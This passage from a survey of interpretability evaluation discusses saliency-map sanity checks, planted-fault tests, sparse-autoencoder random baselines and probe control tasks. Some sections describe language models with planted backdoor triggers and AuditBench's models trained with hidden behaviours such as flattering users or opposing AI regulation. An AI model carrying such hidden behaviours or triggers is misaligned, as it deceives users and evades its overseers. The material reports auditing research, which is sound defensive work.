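R8 is also impossible to satisfy for some models. Methods such as LIME and RISE need only a model's outputs, so people can use them on a commercial system whose weights they can't see or change. These users can't run the weight test or retrain the system on shuffled labels. Under R1, authors state whether they treat the model as a black box, but R8 makes no exception for black-box models. Sarpong and Commey's own results table has no entries for LIME or RISE on either test.

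R9 is less demanding than their own advice. They discuss a study by Tomsett and colleagues which found that the method ranked best by one measure of faithfulness is often ranked worst by another. They conclude that researchers should use several measures and report the disagreements. But an author could satisfy R9 by reporting only the most flattering measure. They recommend Quantus for the calculations, which would at least make it easy for a reviewer to ask for a second measure.

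R8 would be new in many fields. Sarpong and Commey's overview of applications includes sanity checks in the standard evaluation of convolutional image models, but not of models for text, tables, graphs or biomedical data. They present the checklist to authors and reviewers as a proposal rather than an agreed community standard, and authors can ignore it unless a journal or conference adopts it.

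## Tests that change the model in a known way

The weight and label tests destroy what a network has learned and check whether its saliency maps change. If a map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. If it changes, the original map may still have been wrong, but the tests can't settle this because nobody knows what a correct map of the trained network looks like. An experimenter can test the map's accuracy more directly by giving the network a known fault. For example, if every bird in the training photographs appears against the sky, the network may learn to recognize the sky. If it does, a faithful map will highlight the sky, not the bird.

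*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced an early benchmark built from models in which some features were known to matter more than others. It found that some attribution methods are more likely than others to give false positives, meaning they overstate a feature's importance.

### Faults in the data, the weights and the input

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorted faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights or the images the model later receives. The four researchers, three of whom had worked on the 2018 paper, state that the first two categories include that paper's sanity checks.

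"Debugging Tests for Model Explanations" tested a fault in the data by training a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network assigned 97 per cent of them to the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. The paper then used SSIM, a measure of image similarity, to compare the maps of 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct map. The first version marks the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. The second version weights the background by the method's own map of the background without the animal, and every method scored at least 0.78 against it.

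They concluded that the methods can reveal this fault. Guided Backpropagation scored about as well as the plain gradient (0.82 against 0.83 on the second comparison), although it doesn't respond to changes in the upper layers in the weight test. But an edge detector would probably do well on that comparison too. It outlines the same bamboo whether or not a dog is in front of it, so its map would match its map of the empty forest. To rule this out, the experimenter also needs maps from a network that ignores the background.

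The methods were less useful for other faults. When the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, every method's maps of a mislabelled picture looked much like those from a network trained with the correct label, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. The 2018 label test shuffled all the labels, a much larger fault than most developers will face, so a method can pass it and still be no help in finding a few wrong labels.

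The weight fault repeated the 2018 weight test, presented as a bug that accidentally resets part of a network. For the third category, the researchers showed pictures of clothes to networks trained on something else. The gradient map from a network trained on digits looked fairly similar to the map from a network trained on clothes (SSIM 0.70), although the two maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders (rank correlation 0.001). Someone who saw only the digit network's map would have little reason to suspect that the network had not been trained on clothes.

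They also asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and the saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
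| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People also rejected a network with a random top layer and one that was given dog breeds it hadn't been trained on. In all these cases except the background fault, they relied mostly on the predictions, which were visibly wrong, and rarely on the maps. With the background fault, most participants said the map didn't highlight the part they expected, and for two of the three methods the median rating was two points lower than for the network without a fault. The maps seemed to make people suspicious, but some still recommended the network. Adebayo and colleagues caution that the participants could judge predictions about dogs for themselves, and that people might rely more on maps for a task they know nothing about.

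### A fault the user doesn't suspect

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on the background knows where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations also help someone with no such suspicion. Three of the four researchers had worked on the 2018 paper.

They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the main example, a network estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of one age group. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They checked whether a network had learned to rely on the added signal by computing

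$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big(f(x_c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network predicts for an ordinary image, $x_c$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class the signal accompanied in training. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

With both kinds of network, they could run the comparison that was missing in 2020. These are the SSIM scores for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

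| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious network with normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the network used it (first row), but also when it didn't (second row). On the dog photographs, the gradient maps even matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. Guided Backpropagation had the highest score in every row, as one would expect from a method that reproduces whatever is in the picture. But its score also differed more between the two networks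 than the gradient's did (by 0.20 against 0.09), so its maps depended partly on what the network had learned.

The third row concerns a developer who has only ordinary X-rays and doesn't know about the tag. If the two networks' maps of these images look the same, they give the developer no hint of the tag. Guided Backpropagation's maps were largely the same. The other three methods scored below 0.4, which the researchers call weak similarity, yet they concluded that none of the methods reveals an unknown signal. The scores alone don't establish this conclusion, but it is plausible, because noisy gradient maps may differ between any two networks and a developer has no normal network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations.

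All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also modified datasets to create known answers, and had already found attribution methods ineffective for signals that aren't visible. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) reported a similar pattern for model visualizations, which exposed highly abnormal models but often missed subtler faults.

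The 2022 paper also included a larger user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals but not others. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output. A control group saw only the predictions. The control group's median rating for the spurious network was 4, with or without a warning. With SmoothGrad, the median was 3, again with or without a warning. Only people who had been warned and had TCAV scores gave a median of 2, which the researchers counted as a rejection. TCAV helped because users could test the tag's effect directly, but they would only do so if they already suspected the tag.

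### Networks that combine several clues

The birds and the X-rays each had one planted clue, but real networks may combine several. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) introduced a benchmark called SMERF to test whether saliency maps can show when a network does this. Its main images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels that contain up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. By choosing the labels, the researchers controlled which objects the network had to use. In one setting, the answer depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. To confirm that the trained network followed the rule, they tested it on new images that differed in a single object.

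They scored each map by the share of its total attribution that fell on a region $R$:

$$\text{AFL}(R) = \sum_{i \in R} e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, after rescaling so that all the scores add up to 1. A map succeeds if more than half of the attribution is on the relevant objects, and fails if the irrelevant objects get more than the relevant ones.

In the two settings where a single object decided the answer, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, the deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation did not. One variant of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed on every combination of objects in both settings. In the five settings with several relevant objects, every method did worse, and only one variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation succeeded on every combination in even one of them. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly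 every object whatever rule the network had learned, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from its maps.

Kim and colleagues discuss the 2018 tests and call their own analysis "orthogonal" to them. They point out that the gradient and Grad-CAM, which passed in 2018, both have failure cases on SMERF. The weight test can't find these failures.

But the black background may have helped some methods. As with the MNIST digits, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can highlight only the white objects, while the gradient can spread its attribution over the whole image. When the researchers replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell well short of the threshold in its worst cases, even with a single relevant object. They had expected the plain background to make the task easier, and they consider their main results a rough upper limit on how well the methods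 would do on real images.

### Newer tests and language models

Planting faults has since become a common way to test new explanation methods. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tested its method by adding a coloured or distinctive patch to some training images and measuring how much of the attribution fell inside it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious sounds, and the classifiers learned four of them. The paper's method clearly identified three of those four, described the other too vaguely, and raised no false alarms.

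The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the test as an exercise. The reader adds a small white square to the corner of every training picture of a car and checks whether the brightest point of the map falls there. It did so on 96 per cent of marked pictures for the gradient map and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM, and on 56 and 92 per cent of unmarked pictures. These results are more encouraging than those from 2022, since the maps pointed to the fault even when the marker was absent. But the test used a conspicuous marker, always in the same place, and someone who didn't know about it might dismiss a bright empty corner as noise.

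One weakness of all these tests is that a trained network may not have learned exactly what the experimenter intended. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided this for data in tables by setting the networks' weights by hand. One of their networks adds the same amount $b$ to the score of every class. The function that turns scores into probabilities, called softmax, ignores such additions:

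$$\text{softmax}(s + b) = \text{softmax}(s)$$

Inputs that affect only $b$ can't change the prediction, so a good method should give them a score of zero. In another network, an input of zero is important, as a heart rate of zero would be to a doctor. A method that multiplies by the input will give that input a score of zero, which is also why it can't highlight a black ball. The benchmark also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular library implements an attribution method. Its review of related work covers Quantus but doesn't mention the 2018 paper.

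For text classifiers, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposed planting a word that reveals the label, confirming that the model uses it, and checking whether attribution methods rank it near the top. Some configurations of these methods that other researchers had dismissed found the planted words better than the recommended configurations did. Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because human annotators can mark the words that should matter but can't know which words the model used.

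Results for larger language models are mixed. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the attribution moves from the word "brilliant" to the planted trigger word "entirely" once the trigger is in the sentence. But high attribution doesn't always identify the cause. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a planted backdoor using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It estimated the effect of removing a feature with activation $h$ on an output measure $M$ as

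$$-h\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

which is gradient times input applied inside the model, with the sign reversed. In the late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped the model produce French, the backdoor's output, even though changing that feature didn't control the backdoor. The researchers therefore used attribution only alongside direct interventions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, changed the input in a known way and left the model unchanged. They applied several attribution methods to the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, using pairs of sentences that differed only slightly. The methods located added sentiment fairly well, scoring 0.792 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they scored 0.520 for deleted sentiment.

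When a model generates text, each new word depends on the prompt and on the words the model has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns that attribution to the model's own earlier words doesn't answer a question about the prompt, and concludes that no single standard can cover all such explanations. An experimenter who plants a trigger in a prompt must therefore specify which output the attribution should explain and what the model is conditioned on.

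### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults are useful only if researchers can learn something from them about faults that nobody planted. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), which cites the 2020 debugging tests, warned that current evaluations might not transfer to real situations and called for a shared collection of faulty models. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which used planted triggers, concedes that real faults may not resemble them but defends the exercise as a "basic sanity check". This defence is fair when a method fails, since one that can't find a conspicuous planted tag is unlikely to find something subtler. Success is harder to interpret, because a method that finds the tag could still miss a fault like the one Adebayo and colleagues mention, in which a real network for detecting hip fractures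 relied on the type of scanner. That kind of fault may leave no visible object for a map to highlight.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of collection that the 2021 paper called for, though it was built to test auditing tools rather than input attribution. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The researchers gave an AI agent various tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. They present their design as a continuation of earlier auditing work, not of the 2018 tests.

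The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. Similarly, people in the 2020 study saw maps that highlighted the wrong part of a picture and still recommended the network.

The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for some models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but made almost no difference for comparable models trained on example conversations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) investigates whether apparent progress in interpretability is partly an artefact of such training choices. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also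 uses planted behaviours but acknowledges that it is unclear whether tools that work on them will work on behaviours that arise naturally.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes five measures for checking the models with planted behaviours. A model should show the planted behaviour reliably and otherwise remain about as capable as the original, because a model damaged by its extra training is a poor guide to how capable models normally work. The paper lists *The Model Organism Lottery* and an earlier study of hidden objectives as reporting only one of the five measures, how often the model shows the planted behaviour.

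## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which gave AuditBench's agent little help, are among the most popular tools for studying the inside of a language model. People judge an SAE much as they once judged saliency maps, by whether its results make sense to a reader, though the reader is now usually another language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results make as much sense when the model under study has random weights. They cite the 2018 saliency paper as the reason for their test.

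### Features and their descriptions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Each number comes from one neuron, and a neuron seldom has one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons.

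An SAE tries to recover those directions. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. The encoder, the first half of the SAE, computes the activities from $x$. The decoder, the second half, stores the directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most features at zero, so only a few of the many thousands of features are active on any token.

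Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory. A person can work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it, but their largest SAE had 131,072 features, so researchers have automated the reading. A language model writes a short description of a feature based on the passages where the feature is most active. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. In fuzzing, the version that Heap and colleagues used, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

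They scored these judgements by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the judging model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. A high score means the description fits the feature, but doesn't show that the language model learned the feature in training.

### A language model with random weights

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on several versions of each model. The versions differ in their layer weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens entering the model.

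| Version | Layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Learned |
| Fully re-randomized | Random | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Initialization | Random, as before training | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

They drew new weights for the two re-randomized versions from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. They trained every SAE on 100 million tokens of text, picked 100 of its features at random, and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write and test the descriptions.

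The trained and random models got similar scores, far above the noise control, although the gap between trained and random was wider in the smaller models. The pattern persisted when the researchers used ten times as much training text on two of the models. On other standard measures of SAE quality, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations, the random models were also closer to the trained model than to the control.

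The noise control has all the trained layers and still scored worst. The description score therefore depended more on whether each token had a consistent vector than on whether the layers had learned anything. The score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. For the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs, with 2 features per activation dimension instead of 64. These were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but their descriptions scored about as well.

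Examples from the largest model illustrate the features of a random network. One feature in layer 20 of the fully re-randomized version was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description, about people or entities with authority over something, was wrong. Another feature, in layer 24 of the version with learned embeddings, was active on "tasks". In the trained model, a feature in layer 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

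To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a feature most and computed the entropy of its activity over tokens, much as Hedström and colleagues had done with the scores in a saliency map. A feature that is active only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and the entropy rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models.

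The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone does not indicate quality. The control's features activated on many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions were poor. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and accurate descriptions, so the two measures together separated trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary, however, and don't claim that it measures abstractness directly.

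Heap and colleagues acknowledge that Bricken and colleagues had already compared a trained one-layer transformer with a random one and found a clear difference. Part of the disagreement may come from where each team placed its SAEs. Bricken and colleagues studied activations inside the model's one processing block. Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding and is added to by every layer. The token's identity may be easier to recover there, even many layers up. The models also differed greatly in size and depth.

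### What a random network preserves

Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why an SAE could find real structure in a random network. Suppose that the input is already a mixture of a few active features:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where $z$ is a list of feature activities, mostly zero, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

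$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are still active. An SAE can look for the new directions just as it would for the old ones. A real network also contains nonlinear steps, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

Heap and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. They passed the data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the network's inputs and outputs. As expected, an SAE could describe the mixed inputs with far fewer active features than it needed for structureless noise. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, because the network had made the noise easier to describe. A random network may therefore add sparse structure of its own. They left open which effect matters more in language models.

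If the structure comes from the text, an SAE that finds a "Stark" feature in a random network has detected a real signal, because the word is in the passage and the network's activations retain a trace of it. Yona and Greenfeld defended saliency methods similarly, pointing out that a random network may respond to the only digit in a picture. But this defence doesn't support using the description score as evidence of what a model learned.

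An early version of Heap and colleagues' paper suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The revised version of January 2026 states only that a high average description score is not enough to prove that SAEs learn meaningful features from trained models, not that they fail to do so. The revised reading is better, since the same SAEs differed on the entropy measure.

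*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, also compares trained and random models, and credits Heap and colleagues for inspiring the comparison. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the trained network's SAEs had only slightly higher description scores than the random network's. But they did much better at sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can recognize a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from one or a few features.

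The random network scored better on another *SAEBench* measure, which tests whether removing the features linked to one class worsens only the classifier for that class. *SAEBench* warns that this comparison may mislead, because the classifiers for the random network were much less accurate to begin with. Even a good baseline can be hard to interpret if randomizing the model also changes the scale of the measurement.

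### Random directions inside the autoencoder

An experimenter can also randomize the SAE and leave the language model unchanged. If the SAE's value lies in its learned directions, it should do much better than an SAE with arbitrary ones. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reported that learned features got better description scores than random directions. Giving the random directions an activation threshold, as an SAE has, made no noticeable difference.

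Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder baseline by fixing one part of the SAE at random values and training the rest around it. They had three versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine each feature's response to the input stay random, and the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
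- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

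Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The result is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always giving the average activation.

Another test edits the features by replacing some of the values for one word with those for a different word. For example, replacing some of the values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

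In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). They give 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance. No single baseline achieved all of these results. These are the averages of three runs for one type of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 features active at a time:

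| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline results for reconstruction and editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, and the headline result for probing came from the frozen decoder. The frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing in single runs with various numbers of active features, well below the trained SAE's 0.72 to 0.74.

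An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others, so the baseline for the editing scores is their average, 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000, and still scored 0.485 for editing. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is thus closer to the score for doing nothing than to the trained SAE's score. In layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could barely distinguish a good SAE from a bad one.

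Across all the models and layers in the statistical tests, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the frozen SAEs "match" the trained ones overall, although the gaps in probing are often small.

### How much the soft-frozen version learns

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline and also the least random, because it can still learn a good deal in training. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, which allows a turn of up to about 37 degrees. A direction that turns straight towards a feature at right angles to its starting direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 to that feature, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity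 of about 0.02.

Korznikov and colleagues defend the limit by calculating that a given feature has less than a 1 in $10^{315}$ chance of lying within reach of any of the SAE's 73,728 random directions, so the soft-frozen SAE almost certainly can't contain that feature exactly. This is correct, but it rules out only a close match. A direction with a similarity of 0.6 to the real feature may be good enough for many tests.

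Their better evidence comes from tightening the limit to 0.95, where a direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 to a feature at right angles to its starting direction. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These scores evidently don't require accurate directions. But editing dropped to about 0.56 when the researchers didn't let the directions move, so the small movement allowed at 0.95 mattered.

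The other two baselines also involve training. The frozen-decoder SAE has a trained encoder, and the decoder directions are trained in the frozen-encoder SAE. For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers also drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43. Such an SAE is a useful comparison for a fully trained one, but its success can't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

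Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the good probing results come partly from the size of the dictionary, because with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any property by chance. The trained SAEs were still only 3 to 8 per cent ahead of the best frozen version when the classifier could use five features at a time, a test that allows for the possibility that features are meant to work in groups. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that people who use SAEs commonly label and change features one at a time, so they need each direction to be right by itself.

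A separate experiment supports their distrust of reconstruction scores. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE had an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another SAE with an explained variance of about 0.67 recovered 3 of the 3,200.

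Unlike real activations, these data have no correlations between features. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly wrong directions.

The title *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* echoes that of the 2018 saliency paper, and Korznikov and colleagues likewise say their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They don't cite the 2018 paper, but they do cite Heap and colleagues, who cite it, so any documented influence is indirect.

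### A method that passes, and later use

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ran a random-weights control on a different way of finding concepts in language models. Their method doesn't train an SAE. It takes a group of words, such as the names of animals, and looks for single dimensions of the activations whose sign is usually the same for those words and different for others. If a share $p$ of the animal words and a share $q$ of the other words have a positive sign in some dimension, its score is

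$$\frac{1 + |p - q|}{2}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, for example, the score is 0.8. They counted a concept as found if its best dimension scored at least 0.75. In the control, they repeated the search on networks with the same architecture and random weights:

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Concepts found, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
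| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

Random networks score above 0.5 partly because the method picks the best of thousands of dimensions. Even in the trained Qwen model, arbitrary groups of 50 words seldom scored above 0.646. Nalagatla and colleagues contrast their own result with the finding about SAEs and random transformers, but they credit that finding to the wrong researchers.

Their method probably passes because it looks for groups of related words. In a random network, "cat" and "horse" have unrelated vectors, so few dimensions will have the same sign for a whole group of animals. The SAE features that survived randomization mostly responded to a single token. Such features get high description scores, but they wouldn't count in a search for groups of words.

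The control shows that the method depends on training, but not which part of the trained network matters. Nalagatla and colleagues also found all 175 concepts in Qwen's learned embeddings, before any layer had processed them. A control with random layers and learned embeddings, like the one Heap and colleagues used, would be a harder test because the method might still find the concepts there. Nalagatla and colleagues used only one random seed.

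Korznikov and colleagues advise anyone proposing a new type of SAE to train all three frozen baselines on the same data, repeat the comparison with several random seeds if possible, and report the gap on each measure instead of a single pass-or-fail result. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so one set of baselines would add about 36 hours. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a paper on the reliability of TopK SAEs, cites their work, but as with the saliency tests, a citation is not evidence that anyone ran the baselines.

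## Randomized networks as a null hypothesis for probes and circuits

Korznikov and colleagues advised only people who build sparse autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper that first appeared in December 2025, recommends a similar comparison for claims about neural networks in general. It argues that researchers who report a finding about a trained network should run the same analysis on null models, which lack the learned mechanism in question, and show that the finding stands out from the null results. The simplest null model is the same network with random weights.

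The paper cites Adebayo and colleagues on the failures of saliency maps, but it traces the idea of such a test to early work on probes and a 2024 paper on circuits, neither of which grew out of the saliency tests.

### Probes and untrained encoders

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. If a probe can predict from a network's representation of a sentence whether the main verb is in the past tense, the representation contains information about tense. But the network may not have learned anything about tense. The information may have come from the words themselves, or the probe may have learned to identify tense during its own training.

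Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, applied ten such tests to encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single list of numbers. They included untrained encoders, which had random weights but received the same learned word vectors as the trained ones. These are some of the accuracies for one type of encoder, in per cent:

| Task | Always guessing the commonest answer | Average of the word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into French |
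|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Whether a noun or verb is out of place | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Sequence of the sentence's main parts | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |

The untrained encoder did just as well as the trained translation encoder at detecting words that don't belong in a sentence, so the trained encoder's large lead over guessing doesn't show that it learned this from training. Training made a large difference only in the last row.

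Conneau and colleagues saw this as a discovery about the encoder's architecture, which must have properties that suit sentences even before training, and didn't present it as a reason to distrust probes. They couldn't fully explain why the untrained encoder did well with misplaced words, since knowing the word order shouldn't help much with that task. Their paper came out in May 2018, five months before *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, so they can't have taken the idea from it.

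Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomized the labels instead of the network. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe sorts words into 45 categories such as noun and adjective. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random category and keeps it wherever it occurs. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its category. They gave the probe credit only for its margin over the control task:

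$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

In tests on ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was hardly any more accurate on the real task, and it could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

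Selectivity also helped distinguish trained from untrained networks when probe accuracy was nearly equal. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was 96.6 per cent accurate, against 96.3 per cent on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the trained layer makes individual words harder to identify, so a probe that still tags them correctly must be using something the layer has computed.

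The control task resembles the label randomization test of 2018, and both papers cite Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random training labels. Hewitt and Liang don't cite the saliency paper, but they cite work from 2017 onwards that used untrained networks or plain word vectors as baselines for probes. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on probes when discussing how much a random network can do. The two tests therefore seem to have developed separately, both drawing on Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

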